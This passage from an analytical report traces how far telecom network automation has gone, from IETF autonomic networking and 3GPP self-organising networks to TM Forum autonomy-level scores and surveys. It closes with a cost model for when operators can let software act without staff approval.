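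Cisco included an early form of autonomic networking in IOS, the operating system of many of its routers and switches. In 2017 it published security advisories about several flaws in the feature. One let an attacker on a neighbouring link crash devices. Another let a device back into the management network after the operator had revoked its certificate, and a third exposed management traffic that should have been encrypted. These flaws were in the mechanism meant to keep intruders out and staff connected, though early software often has such bugs.

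Cisco's early start did not lead to general use. Eckert and Liu (October 2025) wrote in *ACP free "Automation Network Infrastructure" for simple in-network automation (aNI)* that "no widely adopted production implementations on commercial routers exist" for the control plane. Eckert edited the control plane standard and co-chaired the working group for years, so he would probably know of a successful product and would have good reason to mention it. But he was also arguing for an alternative, which gave him some reason to stress the difficulties. The statement also doesn't rule out trials or products with few users.

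In slides for a meeting in July 2025, Eckert listed what makes the control plane hard to build: routing, virtual routers, additional interfaces and encryption. All of these require changes deep in a router's operating system. The manufacturer has to add a second, hidden network to the software that forwards customers' traffic, which Eckert and Liu note is especially hard on older systems. BRSKI and GRASP, by contrast, can run as ordinary programs.

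Their proposal keeps those two protocols and drops the control plane. They call it the "automation Network Infrastructure" and abbreviate it aNI, with a small "a" to distinguish it from the full ANI.

| | Full ANI | Eckert and Liu's aNI |
|---|---|---|
| Path for management traffic | A separate encrypted network that builds itself | The connections that the operator has already configured |
| After a serious misconfiguration | Staff and agents can still reach the routers | Most connections between distant routers fail too |
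| A newly enrolled router | Reachable through the control plane | Reachable only through a neighbour that relays its traffic |
| Older, unencrypted management protocols | The tunnels protect them | Operators need encrypted versions of them |
| Work for the manufacturer | Changes deep in the router's software | Ordinary programs, possibly short scripts |

Eckert and Liu consider it acceptable that the lighter scheme does not protect older protocols, because encrypted versions have become more common since the group designed the control plane. The scheme also depends on the operator's configuration, which is harder to accept. An agent that breaks the network's routing may also lose the means to repair it, which the control plane was designed to prevent. The scheme may suit agents that collect data or hand out addresses, but it looks riskier for agents that change routes.

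### BRSKI without the rest

BRSKI had a better chance of spreading on its own. It becomes useful once one manufacturer runs a signing service and one customer runs a registrar, and it solves a problem that factories and building managers share with telecom companies.

*Minutes IETF110* (Dang, 2021) records that in March 2021 Michael Richardson, one of BRSKI's designers, told the working group that OPC, an industrial standards foundation, was interested in adopting the protocol. OPC's members wanted the vouchers in a signature format their devices already supported, because BRSKI's own format would have required new code. The group took up the request, although it meant that registrars would have to support more than one format. That November, according to IETF minutes, engineers successfully tested a version of BRSKI for small devices at a hackathon. These are encouraging signs, but they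 fall well short of regular use in operators' networks.

People are also still proposing new uses for GRASP. A draft submitted in March (IETF, 2026) would use it to distribute information about available computing power, so that a network could send each request to a suitable data centre. The draft assumes that the control plane is already in place.

### The cost of needing everyone

Eckert and colleagues write that a network can start up by itself only if every device along the path supports the control plane and a joining protocol such as BRSKI. If half of an operator's routers support both, they are scattered at random, and a typical path crosses five routers, the chance that all five support both is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. When 90% of the routers support both, the chance is still only 59%.

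Real networks are more favourable than this, because operators often replace equipment one region at a time. Engineers can also bridge a gap by configuring a tunnel across the unsupported routers. But each tunnel requires manual work and depends on the main network's configuration, so it brings back some of the trouble the control plane was meant to remove.

The first manufacturer to build the control plane therefore pays the full engineering cost, while most of its customers gain little until its competitors build it too. An operator that bought all its routers from one supplier could benefit sooner, but it would have less need for a common standard. Like IBM's customers, operators had substitutes. They could pay for a separate management network, send technicians to remote sites or prepare routers before shipping them, and none of these required rival manufacturers to cooperate.

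Because the routers never became widely available, few operators had to decide whether to trust them. Distrust may have had an effect earlier. If large operators had insisted on the control plane when they bought equipment, manufacturers might have accepted the cost, and perhaps the operators didn't insist because they didn't want routers to manage themselves. The engineering difficulties that Eckert and Liu describe are real, but they don't rule out weak demand as a second cause. Either way, the years from 2014 to 2025 can't be counted as a period in which operators considered unattended action and refused it.

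## Self-organising mobile networks and zero-touch programmes

Self-organising functions for mobile networks reached far more equipment than the IETF's protocols did. Manufacturers built many of these functions into the 4G base stations that operators were already buying. In *RIC as the Next Generation SON for Open RAN and More* (2021), the analyst Stéphane Téral described the built-in functions as free and present in every 4G network.

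3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2008) explains why operators needed self-organising networks. In 3G networks, a separate controller managed each group of base stations. The 4G design removed that controller, and 3GPP expected operators to need more base stations to cover the same area. Operators also wanted to buy base stations from different makers. Automation would limit the number of staff needed to plan, configure and tune all this equipment.

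The requirements covered setting up new base stations, keeping lists of neighbouring cells, tuning handovers, improving coverage and capacity, and repairing faults. 3GPP thought it could standardise only some of these functions in the first release, and it left the algorithms to the manufacturers. The software could run in the base stations (distributed), in the operator's management system (centralised), or partly in each (hybrid).

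### How a base station learns about a neighbour

A phone can keep its connection while it moves only if its current cell knows which cells are nearby. Engineers used to maintain these lists by hand. 3GPP's *Support for self-configuration and self-optimisation* describes the function that took over the job, automatic neighbour relations. Suppose an operator has just switched on cell B, and a phone connected to cell A comes within range of it:

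1. Detect. Cell A's base station routinely instructs phones to measure the signals around them. The phone reports a signal from B, together with B's physical cell identity, a short number that other cells further away may also use.
2. Identify. The base station doesn't recognise the number, so it instructs the phone to read the globally unique identity that B broadcasts. It may have to schedule a pause in its own transmissions to the phone so that the phone can listen to B.
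3. Report. The phone sends back B's global identity, along with codes for B's area and for the operators that use the cell.
4. Add. The base station enters B in its list of neighbours. If it has no network address for B's base station, it requests one through the core network, and the two base stations can then open a direct link.

Cell A can now hand phones over to B. This relation is one-way, so B needs its own entry for A. 3GPP's current 5G specification begins the procedure the same way.

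No engineer approves the new entry, so this is a closed loop. The operator's staff can still add or delete entries, and can mark a neighbour so that the software never removes it or never uses it for handovers. The base station also reports changes to the list to the management system.

This job was easy to delegate to software. The evidence is direct, because a phone has received the new cell's signal. A mistake affects one list at one cell, and staff can reverse it. A poor entry may cause failed handovers, but Téral notes that a centralised system can detect and block neighbours that perform badly.

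### Two functions that move the same threshold

Load balancing and handover tuning are harder to run unattended, because both change when a cell starts to hand a phone over to another cell. In simplified terms, cell A starts a handover when neighbouring cell B's signal is stronger than its own by a set margin.

Load balancing changes the margin to move traffic. Neighbouring base stations exchange reports of how busy they are and how much capacity they have left. If cell A is congested and cell B has room, A's base station can propose a smaller margin so that phones near the edge of A move to B sooner. B's base station may refuse and reply with the range of changes it would allow.

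Handover tuning changes the margin to prevent lost connections. The software classifies each failure by what happened before it and where the phone reconnected:

- Too late: the phone had been in A for a long time, lost its connection and reconnected to B. This is common along motorways and railway lines, where phones move fast.
- Too early: the phone had just moved to B, or was still moving, when the connection failed, and it went back to A. This often happens in dense cities, where B's signal may reach a small island inside A's area.
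- Wrong cell: the phone had just moved to B, or was still moving, and reconnected to a third cell.

Many late handovers call for a smaller margin, and many early ones for a larger margin.

Suppose A is crowded and the margin is 3 decibels. Load balancing lowers it to 0, and phones at the edge move to B. Some are too far from B to keep a good connection, so their calls drop and they return to A. The handover software detects a rise in early handovers and raises the margin back to 3. Cell A becomes crowded again, and load balancing lowers the margin again. Each function corrects a real problem and works as designed, but together they leave customers alternating between slow service and dropped calls.

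In 2011, Kephart listed the interaction of control loops among the unsolved problems of autonomic computing. 3GPP's engineers had warned of one version of this problem in 2008, when they wrote that different manufacturers' algorithms could produce "ping-pong effects and swinging phenomena". Their general requirements that year did not require suppliers to prevent functions from interfering with each other, but the 2025 edition does.

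### How a coordinator settles the conflict

3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* (2012) assigns conflicts between SON functions to a coordinator. Under its definition, functions conflict when they try to change the same or related settings and at least one may miss its target as a result. The operator gives the coordinator several kinds of policy for handling these conflicts.

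A priority rule might always favour handover tuning, which protects calls but leaves cell A crowded. Freezing the margin for a set period stops the swinging, though customers get whichever value came last. The operator can also restrict the margin to a preferred range, such as 1 to 2 decibels, or weight the functions' targets.

An operator can use weights to compromise between reducing failed handovers and reducing slow service. In the invented figures below, the operator treats one percentage point of failed handovers as equal to either five or ten points of slow service, and a lower score is better.

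| Margin | Customers with slow service | Failed handovers | Score with weight 5 | Score with weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 2% | 3% | 17 | 32 |
| 1 dB | 4% | 1% | 9 | 14 |
| 2 dB | 7% | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |
| 3 dB | 10% | 0.5% | 12.5 | 15 |

Load balancing alone would choose 0, and handover tuning alone would choose 3. The coordinator chooses 1 with the lower weight and 2 with the higher one. The weights serve much the same purpose as IBM's utility functions and raise the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide how many slow downloads are as bad as a dropped call.

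A coordinator close to the equipment handles the conflict first. If it can't resolve it, it passes the conflict up to the network management system, where either the system or the staff who use it can set the value. Under the 3GPP design, the software also checks after each change whether the network is working better, and can restore the previous settings if it isn't.

Noticing the conflict may be the hardest part. In 3GPP's example, a coverage function changes a cell's list of neighbours, which affects handover tuning without changing the handover margin. A coordinator that waits for clear evidence of harm may also act after the traffic has changed. Ong, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2021) found that existing coordination mechanisms commonly respond to problems after they appear and can be very slow when conditions change quickly, and they recommended designing coordination into 6G networks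 from the beginning.

### Which functions operators used

3GPP had planned for caution in its 2008 requirements, which called for an easy transition from open to closed loops "as the network operator gains more trust" in the functions' reliability. Staff could remove the approval points all at once or gradually, and return to manual operation if the network behaved unexpectedly. ETSI's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2025), the latest edition of the same standard, retains this wording. That alone is weak evidence of continued distrust, because standards bodies often carry old text forward.

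Surveys show that operators adopted the functions quickly. Infonetics Research's *Mobile Operators Leaning on Self Organizing Networks to Keep Opex in Check* reported that 87% of the operators in its 2013 survey had deployed self-organising functions, "up 27% from a year ago". The earlier figure was 60% if Infonetics meant percentage points, or about 69% if it meant a relative increase. The participants served a quarter of the world's mobile subscribers, so the sample included some very large operators. But an operator could presumably be counted after switching on one function in part of its network, and the published results don't separate functions that made changes automatically from those that only recommended changes to staff.

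The evidence for individual functions is patchier:

| Function | What the software changes | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour relations | The list of cells available for handover | The most common function in an early Infonetics survey; closed-loop by design |
| Load balancing and handover tuning | The handover margin | Built into 4G base stations, according to Téral; operators can switch them off and limit their range |
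| Coverage and capacity | Settings such as antenna tilt and transmission power | Téral lists it as commonly deployed, but Cisco found many antennas that nobody had adjusted since installation |
| Self-healing | Settings that restore service after a fault | Still "a work in progress" as a real-time closed loop in 2021, according to Téral |

Mobile Europe's *Infonetics confirms "retro-SON" deployments* covers the early survey. Téral, who ran it, was surprised that some large operators had installed self-organising functions in their 3G networks. Cisco, which was selling software to adjust antennas, observed that operators had paid for antennas they could tilt remotely, but that their engineers had no time to work out better angles. This suggests that a lack of labour could leave useful equipment idle, as IBM had argued, but it doesn't show that operators would have let software tilt the antennas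 unattended.

Téral's claim about every 4G network also calls for caution, because the same paper refers to "many networks lacking a SON component". The phrase apparently describes networks that have functions built into their base stations but no system that manages the whole network. Base station makers included the built-in functions at no extra charge. Centralised systems were a niche business, worth $1.3 billion in 2020 and served by about a dozen specialists. These systems were expensive to integrate because the interfaces to the base stations were not standardised. Téral produced the paper with Mavenir, which was selling a more open replacement and stood to gain from this criticism.

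In the early Infonetics survey, 80% of respondents rated complexity as the greatest barrier, and a majority also considered the technology immature and unproven. In 2013 a large majority named "overall implementation" as the main technical challenge. Téral, then at Infonetics, noted the operators' "unease with automation that minimizes human intervention". According to Pipeline's *SON*, some products included an open-loop mode, in which engineers could approve or reject each improvement, specifically to reassure operators. Supporters of the mode expected it to ease engineers into automation.

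STL Partners' *End-to-end network automation* (2020) found that most operators' live network automation still followed fixed rules under human oversight, and recommended that they automate decisions as well. In a later RCR Wireless report on 5G, an industry interviewee called the point at which operators would let closed loops run without human intervention "the $1 billion question".

Operators therefore accepted self-organising software within a few years of the first standard, and some of it acted unattended from the start, but they were slower to let it make broader decisions. They cited both distrust and practical difficulties, and "unproven" could mean that the software had failed to earn their confidence or that nobody had yet tested it enough.

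### Cisco's purchase and sale

Adoption of the functions also did not ensure the success of the companies selling them. In 2013 Cisco announced that it would buy Intucell, an Israeli maker of self-organising network software, for $475 million in cash and employee retention incentives. Seven years later it sold its self-organising network business to the Indian company HCL for $49,999,000 (HCL Technologies, 2020), about a tenth of what it had agreed to pay for Intucell.

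Cisco (2020) said that the product required "extensive customization as each customer deployment is unique", and that HCL was better suited to this work. Companies rarely give unflattering reasons for a sale, but this explanation is consistent with Téral's account of costly integration. The two prices don't measure how useful the software was, because the first included payments to keep staff, and by the time of the sale base station makers were giving away many of the basic functions.

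Even Ericsson, a leading supplier of those functions, has since criticised them. *Goodbye SON, hello rApps* (Daniels, 2025), which announced an Ericsson broadcast, said that self-organising networks had provided "limited value in comparison with its initial promise". Ericsson blamed proprietary interfaces and a narrow focus on radio data. It was promoting rApps, programs that run on a more open management platform, so it had a reason to describe the older technology as a disappointment. But the complaint about interfaces is credible, since Mavenir's paper and Cisco's explanation point to the same problem.

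### ETSI's layers of control loops

The self-organising functions mostly operated within the radio network, but a customer's call or video link also crosses cables and central computers. In 2019, ETSI's zero-touch group, founded in 2017, published its architecture for managing the whole path.

The architecture divides a network into management domains, such as the radio network, the transport network that carries traffic between sites, and the core network. Each domain collects and analyses its own data and controls its own equipment. An end-to-end layer above them manages the services that customers buy. Control loops can run inside each domain and in the end-to-end layer.

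Suppose a hospital's video link must keep its delay to 50 milliseconds or less. The end-to-end layer allows 20 for the radio domain, 20 for transport and 10 for the core. Then congestion raises the transport delay to 30. The transport domain's loop looks for another route, but the best one still takes 25. The domain reports that it can't meet its target, and the end-to-end loop tries to save 5 milliseconds in the other domains. If the radio domain can cut its delay to 15 by giving the hospital's traffic higher priority, the link meets its target again.

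As in IBM's Unity, the upper layer can manage each domain without details of its internal workings, which is useful when different suppliers built the domains. It does require every domain to report its performance accurately and accept new targets through compatible interfaces. ETSI could specify those interfaces, but suppliers had to build them and operators had to buy them. ETSI's goal of "100% automation" was an industry ambition that did not commit any operator to a date.

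### AT&T's platform

The American operator AT&T planned to replace specialised hardware with centrally controlled software in 75% of its network by 2020. In 2016 it described ECOMP (Enhanced Control, Orchestration, Management and Policy), the platform it had built to manage this software.

ECOMP included the parts of a control loop. Engineers described a service and its policies in advance. Once the service was running, collectors gathered data, analysis programs checked the data for problems, and a policy engine selected a response, which controllers carried out. For example, if a software firewall became overloaded, the platform could start a second copy, whereas a technician would have had to install another hardware firewall.

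In 2017 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, combined ECOMP with Open-O, a similar project backed by Chinese operators, to form the Open Network Automation Platform (ONAP). Any operator could use and modify it. AT&T later reported that it had reached its 75% target, which counted network functions that had moved into software. The target did not measure how many decisions software made without approval, so an operator could meet it while engineers still authorised every important change.

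ONAP's influence on other operators is easier to find in designs and trials than in live networks. Téral describes ONAP's optimisation framework as a forerunner of the newer radio controllers. VIAVI, which sells network testing tools, described a closed-loop radio trial that used equipment from several suppliers and was based partly on ONAP specifications. It took place in a Deutsche Telekom laboratory, so a bad decision could not cut off any customers.

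### The pledges to reach Level 4

Operators began to commit publicly to autonomy itself in the 2020s. By December 2024, according to TM Forum, more than 60 operators had signed its Autonomous Networks Manifesto and pledged to work towards Level 4, at which software decides and acts on its own.

Clark (2025), in *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations*, reported that 31 large operators and suppliers, including Telefónica, Orange, China Mobile and MTN, had committed in 2023 to achieving Level 4 by 2025. TM Forum gave a narrower account, counting only "a handful" of operators that had publicly adopted Level 4 scenarios. These operators aimed to reach Level 4 for operational flows in some domains between 2025 and 2027.

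The difference affects how to score the pledges. An operator that automated the handling of one kind of radio fault by the end of 2025 could claim success under TM Forum's description, while a reader of Clark's summary might expect a whole network at Level 4. The signatories also included suppliers, which can sell Level 4 products but don't decide how much autonomy an operator allows those products.

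Some executives were careful about the scope from the beginning. Indra Mardiatna, chief technology officer of the Indonesian operator Telkomsel, told TM Forum that "maybe some use cases" could reach the necessary maturity by 2025, but that very complex ones needed more data and time. The rest of the industry had more modest plans. According to TM Forum findings cited by Clark, just over 60% of operators planned to reach Level 3 or higher by 2028, three years after the most ambitious signatories were due to reach Level 4. TM Forum's 2026 survey suggests that few companies met the 2025 deadline across their whole networks.

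## How autonomy is scored and where operators stand

Operators that pledged to reach Level 4 needed a way to show they had done so. TM Forum published a grading method in 2021 but did not standardise the detailed scoring, so operators with similar networks could give themselves different grades. In 2024 a group of operators and suppliers agreed on fuller criteria and built them into a questionnaire, the Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool, which TM Forum described that December.

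### Scoring one job at a time

The tool doesn't grade a whole network. An operator grades one job at a time:

1. Choose the job. The operator picks one operation flow, such as handling faults, in one part of the network, such as the radio network. TM Forum calls this combination a scenario.
2. Answer the questions. They cover the five activities in TM Forum's table of levels: awareness, analysis, decision, execution and intent. Each activity contains several tasks.
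3. Combine the answers. The tool weights them and produces a score, often a fraction such as 2.8.
4. Have the score checked. This step is optional. TM Forum introduced it in 2025, and CCS Insight (2025), in *Practical AI-Powered Network Innovations at DTW Ignite 2025*, described it as an independent benchmark.

A combined score can hide who makes the decisions. Suppose the five activities count equally, which is simpler than TM Forum's weighting, and an operator scores 4 each for awareness, analysis and execution, 3 for intent and 2 for decision. The average is 3.4, which sounds close to Level 4, but staff still decide on every repair. The decision score is therefore needed alongside the total to judge how much the software does unattended.

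In June 2026 NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, received the country's first Level 4 validation. The validation was for protecting the speed of its fixed wireless service, which delivers broadband to homes by radio, during atmospheric ducting. In this weather condition, the air bends radio signals and causes interference that slows customers' connections. According to Ericsson (2026), which supplied the software, an AI agent translates the service goal into tasks, monitors the network, predicts a slowdown and finds the cause. It then compares possible fixes, carries one out, and can reverse it. TM Forum confirmed the highest option in all eight areas it assessed, for a score of 4.0.

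This closed loop runs on a live network that serves 800,000 homes and businesses, but it handles only one task. The certificate covers the quality of one service, so the score would be the same even if NBN Co connected every new customer by hand.

Ericsson also says the agent needs no human intervention "in the standard operational flow", but it doesn't define that flow or report how often events fall outside it. A system that passes one event in a hundred to staff and one that passes one in three could both fit the description. Telecoms Tech News recommends asking how often events go to staff and who is on duty when they do. It also cites the research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

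### What the validated scores cover

The best collection of scores comes from Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*. By early 2026, 45 operators had used the tool on at least one job, and about 55% of the assessments dealt with fault management. The average score varied greatly with the type of work:

| Type of work | Average score |
|---|---|
| Energy saving, service assurance and network optimisation | 3.9 |
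| Fault management | 2.7 |
| Network change | 1.9 |

Operators reported the least autonomy in network change, which means adjusting a live network's equipment or configuration for tasks ranging from setting up a service to upgrading the network. Bain judged that most operators were still at Level 1 or 2 across all their work. Bain collaborates with TM Forum on the tool and has an interest in its success, but this gives it no obvious reason to understate operators' progress.

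Bain also found that the average score rose by about 1.1 points between 2024 and 2025, to 3.7. This probably overstates the improvement, because operators choose which jobs to test. TM Forum's 2024 pilot concentrated on fault management, where two dozen operators averaged 2.8 in the radio network and 2.5 in the core. If operators later tested more energy-saving systems, the average would rise without any change in the networks. A better measure is one operator's score on the same job over time. The validated score for radio faults at AIS, a Thai operator, rose substantially, from 3.2 in October 2024 to 3.8 in November 2025.

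Counts of validations are harder to interpret. Telecoms Tech News reported 40 validations at 17 operators as of June 2026. In November, TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reported more than 35 awards at a TM Forum event in Asia. Bain had already counted about 40 validations at 13 operators, so it isn't clear whether the June figure is a running total or one event's awards. The figures therefore shouldn't be added together.

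A validated score can be below Level 4. AIS's was 3.8, although Telecoms Tech News describes validations as counts of jobs that have reached Level 4. Most of the validations Bain counted came from Asia.

Because each certificate is narrow, companies can announce many "firsts". In June 2025, Ericsson and the Danish operator TDC NET announced an industry first at Level 4, for saving energy in the radio network. That October, Ericsson and the Malaysian operator DNB achieved a "world-first" Level 4 validation, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Global Mobile Trends 2026*. TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) reported that the two companies received a Level 4 validation for handling radio faults in November 2026.

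### What the surveys found

Surveys usually ask people to grade their whole company. TM Forum's figure of 21% at Level 3 or above comes from its March 2026 report, which drew on 125 people at 80 companies, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. The figure was 19% the year before, a difference of two or three people in a group of that size. The 19% matches TM Forum's December 2024 survey. Webb (2025), in *A regional guide to autonomous networks progress*, had already found 21% for TM Forum, so the surveys show no clear rise since early 2025.

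Capgemini (2024) placed 7% of operators at Level 3 or above at the end of 2023. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a 2025 study with TM Forum, 22% of executives chose Level 3 and 6% chose Level 4. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, wrote in March 2026 that more than two thirds of operators were at Level 2 or below. Tejas Rao, a managing director at the consultancy Accenture, gave the most pessimistic figure, telling Fierce Network that roughly 79% of operators were at Level 0 or 1.

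| Survey | Date | Respondents | Share at Level 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capgemini | End of 2023 | 435 telecom professionals | 7% |
| TM Forum | Published December 2024 | 111 people at 82 companies | 19% |
| Webb | February–April 2025 | 141 people at 91 companies | 21% |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | 2025 | 200 executives in six countries | 28% |
| Accenture, in Fierce Network | Early 2026 | "A few hundred" executives | At most 21% |
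| TM Forum, in Fierce Network | Published March 2026 | 125 people at 80 companies | 21% |
| GSMA Intelligence | Published March 2026 | Not given | Less than a third |

Most results since late 2024 are compatible, with roughly a fifth to a third of companies at Level 3 or above. Accenture is the outlier, with 79% at Levels 0 and 1, compared with Webb's 48%. TM Forum's 2026 survey also has a figure of 79%, but that is the share below Level 3, which includes companies at Level 2.

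Accenture later published *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026), which appears to report the same survey, of 250 executives in January and February 2026. The published summary omits the 79% figure and places most operators "in the intermediate stages", which is hard to reconcile with 79% being at the bottom two levels. It also describes Levels 4 and 5 as "conditional to highly autonomous", but TM Forum uses those names for Levels 3 and 4. Accenture and its respondents may have used the scale differently from TM Forum, so the 79% should count for less than the other figures.

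NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* reported that 88% of organisations were between Levels 1 and 3, another widely quoted figure. That range is wide enough to be consistent with almost any of the other surveys. Only about a quarter of the responses came from operators. The other respondents included software suppliers, equipment makers and consultants, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence drives autonomous networks, customer service gains*.

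How a survey words its question can affect the results more than whom it samples. *Leveling Up with Autonomous Network Operations* reports a 2024 survey by the research firm Heavy Reading in which respondents graded each part of the network separately. On average, 46% chose Level 3 or above, more than twice the share in TM Forum's surveys, which grade whole companies. About 10% chose Level 5, full autonomy. That is hard to believe, since TM Forum thought it "highly unlikely" that even the 5% who claimed Level 4 in its own 2024 survey had reached it across their operations. Some Heavy Reading respondents had probably graded their best system.

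### What operators expected

Operators have repeatedly expected to move faster than they did. In TM Forum's first survey, in early 2020, nobody reported Level 3 and only 4% reported Level 2, but about 40% saw a clear path to Level 4 within four years. In early 2025, 69% of Webb's respondents expected to be at Level 3 or above by 2026, including 23% at Level 4. The March 2026 survey found only 21% at Level 3 or above, though the year was not over.

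Operators now usually aim to reach Level 4 or above by 2030. Telecoms Tech News reported in 2026 that 81% had this target, but it may have been repeating an old figure, since TM Forum's December 2024 survey gave the same percentage. Webb found 85%. Only about one in three of the executives Accenture surveyed expected Level 4 or 5 by 2030.

The samples may explain part of this difference, since people who answer TM Forum's surveys probably work at companies already interested in its programme. Some respondents may also have been thinking of a single job and others of a whole company, which is far harder to automate to Level 4. TM Forum attributed the high expectations partly to optimism bias, noting that respondents had overestimated their companies' progress "year after year".

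Operators adopted AI tools faster than they moved up the autonomy levels. In TM Forum's 2024 survey, 17% of respondents had introduced generative AI into network operations. By March 2026 the share was about 32%. Much of this use can help staff without taking decisions away from them, for example by summarising fault reports or searching technical manuals, so it needn't raise an operator's level.

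### Public claims and private ones

At FutureNet World, a 2026 conference in London, operators on stage described their networks as Level 3.4, 3.7 or 4. But Kailem Anderson, an executive at the software company Blue Planet, told Fierce Network that one "extremely large carrier in North America" had privately acknowledged being somewhere between Levels 1 and 2 (*How automated are operator networks today*, 2026).

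This evidence is secondhand and concerns an unnamed company, and Blue Planet sells automation software, so it benefits when operators think they need more automation. Still, the evidence is consistent with Bain's judgement that most operators are at Level 1 or 2 overall.

Some of the gap can arise without dishonesty, because a company's average level can be lower than the level of its most automated service. In 2024 a manager at Orange told TM Forum that the company was at Level 2 on average. A year later IBM's researchers reported that Orange ran one service, software-managed links between business customers' sites, at Level 4. A company will naturally mention the Level 4 service in a press release. Orange's Roberto Kung told IBM that "it doesn't make sense to force Level 4 everywhere", so a low average may also reflect a deliberate choice.

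Fierce Network reported that TM Forum had found the measuring tool too subjective and high-level, and was working on improvements. Independent validation can catch an operator that exaggerates its answers, but it helps less when a question is so vague that two honest assessors could disagree.

Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Nokia and ZTE, which sell network equipment and automation, sponsored TM Forum's December 2024 report. Amdocs and Pegasystems, which sell automation software, sponsored the webinar for TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026), and people who request the report agree to let TM Forum share their contact details with its sponsor. IBM, Accenture and NVIDIA also sell to operators. These interests could bias the results in either direction, because a seller can use a high figure to warn customers that competitors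 are ahead or a low one to persuade them that they need help.

### The gains operators report

China Mobile, one of the world's biggest operators, reports the largest gains. According to TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, the company says that reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres cut back-office operations and maintenance staffing by more than 30% and the average time to resolve faults and customer complaints by 30%. But China Mobile supplied these figures itself, and the article gives no starting date and no comparison with centres that remained at a lower level. Other changes, such as newer equipment, could account for part of the improvement.

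TM Forum has validated scores of 4.0 for fault handling in the internet networks of two China Mobile subsidiaries, Henan and Guangdong. The scores support the claim that the company has automated the work, but they don't show how much money or time the automation saved.

In a smaller project, China Mobile's Fujian subsidiary and ZTE used a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network, to test adjustments around 25 road intersections. Average speeds rose from 12 to 18 megabits per second, and complaints fell from five to two per 10,000 users. The area had 30,000 customers, so if the rates refer to them, complaints fell from about 15 to 6, which is weaker evidence than the increase in speed. ZTE helped sponsor the report that described the case.

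Results elsewhere are mostly more modest. Indonesia's Telkomsel reported 6% faster repairs and 12.6% less lost traffic from a trial of predictive operations. TDC NET's Level 4 energy system cut the energy used per gigabyte transmitted by about 5%. IBM's researchers say TM Forum certified that result, as well as efficiency gains of up to 90% in one planning task at Vivo, Telefónica's Brazilian company. CCS Insight wrote more cautiously that Vivo "claimed" its gains.

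T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said that the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a severe winter storm in the United States in January 2026. That number measures the network's activity, not how many customers kept their connections because of the adjustments.

IBM's researchers describe a large, unnamed Asia-Pacific operator that built a platform to find the cause and location of a fault at the press of a button. The share of problems solved on the customer's first call then rose from 80% to 91%, and the time to process a fault fell by 20 minutes. These figures are also the operator's own, but they suggest that better diagnosis can bring much of the benefit while staff still approve the repairs.

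## When it pays to let software act without approval

Even if software diagnoses faults well, its operator needs a reason to stop having staff approve the repairs. The operator can decide by comparing the cost of approval with the harm it prevents.

### The break-even point

Letting software make a change without approval is worthwhile when the cost of approving it, c, is greater than the expected extra loss from skipping approval, p × L. Here L is the loss from a harmful error, and p is the extra chance of such an error when nobody approves the change. Equivalently, p must be less than c/L.

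The extra chance, p, covers only the harmful changes that reviewers would have caught, because the ones they miss do the same damage with or without an approval step. If the software proposes a harmful change with probability q, and reviewers catch a share r of those changes, then p = q × r.

As a hypothetical example, suppose approval costs $200 and a serious error costs $5 million. Letting the software act without approval then pays only if p, the probability of a serious error, is below 200/5,000,000, or 1 in 25,000.

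The software may already be that reliable, but the operator has to find out. It can run the software in an open loop and count how many recommendations in a row would have done no harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a formula for this, known as the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit on its probability, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. If the complication has probability p, the probability of n operations in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n × p ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

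To bring 3/n down to 1 in 25,000, the operator needs 75,000 runs without a harmful error, which takes about four years at 50 runs a day. Software that makes one harmful error per 100,000 runs is four times as reliable as necessary, but it would still have about an even chance of failing the test by making at least one in 75,000.

The trial takes 3L/c runs, so its approvals cost 3L, or $15 million here, three times the loss from a single error. An operator that only wanted to come out ahead on average could stop requiring approval earlier. If it began with no idea of the error rate, it could use a standard estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, which falls to the break-even rate after about 25,000 runs, or 16 months. Demanding 95% confidence is therefore cautious, but understandable when a mistake could cut off emergency calls.

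### Rollback as a condition of trust

Now suppose that the software makes as many mistakes as before but can detect a harmful change and reverse it automatically, which cuts the loss from $5 million to $50,000. The break-even probability rises to 1 in 250, so 750 clean runs are enough, which takes 15 days at 50 runs a day. An operator that wants to let software act without approval may therefore gain more from better rollback than from better predictions.

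Autonomic computing researchers reached a similar view early on. In a 2011 keynote for IBM, Kephart summarised Berkeley work on systems that restart small parts of themselves very quickly. According to the slides, "occasional mistaken reboots are ok" if restarts are fast enough.

If rollback itself fails once in 100 errors, the average loss per error is 0.99 × $50,000 + 0.01 × $5 million, or $99,500, and the operator needs about twice as many clean runs as it would if rollback always worked. But engineers can test rollback without waiting for the software to make a mistake. By the rule of three, 300 successful tests would show that rollback fails less than once in 100 attempts, provided the tests resemble real failures.

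Some changes are difficult or impossible to undo. A database may have reorganised large amounts of data, or a router may have cut the connection needed to receive the correction, which is the problem the IETF's control plane was meant to solve. Rolling back a change also can't restore an emergency call that has already failed.

*From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), an account of AI operations in cloud networks, recommends building trust by starting with low-risk incidents that happen often. The arithmetic supports this, because fewer clean runs are required when the potential loss is low, and frequent incidents supply those runs sooner. Adding a neighbour to a 4G base station's list is a low-risk, frequent task. Upgrading the core of a network is risky and infrequent, which may partly explain why Bain found much lower autonomy scores for network change than for energy saving.

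### What the calculation leaves out

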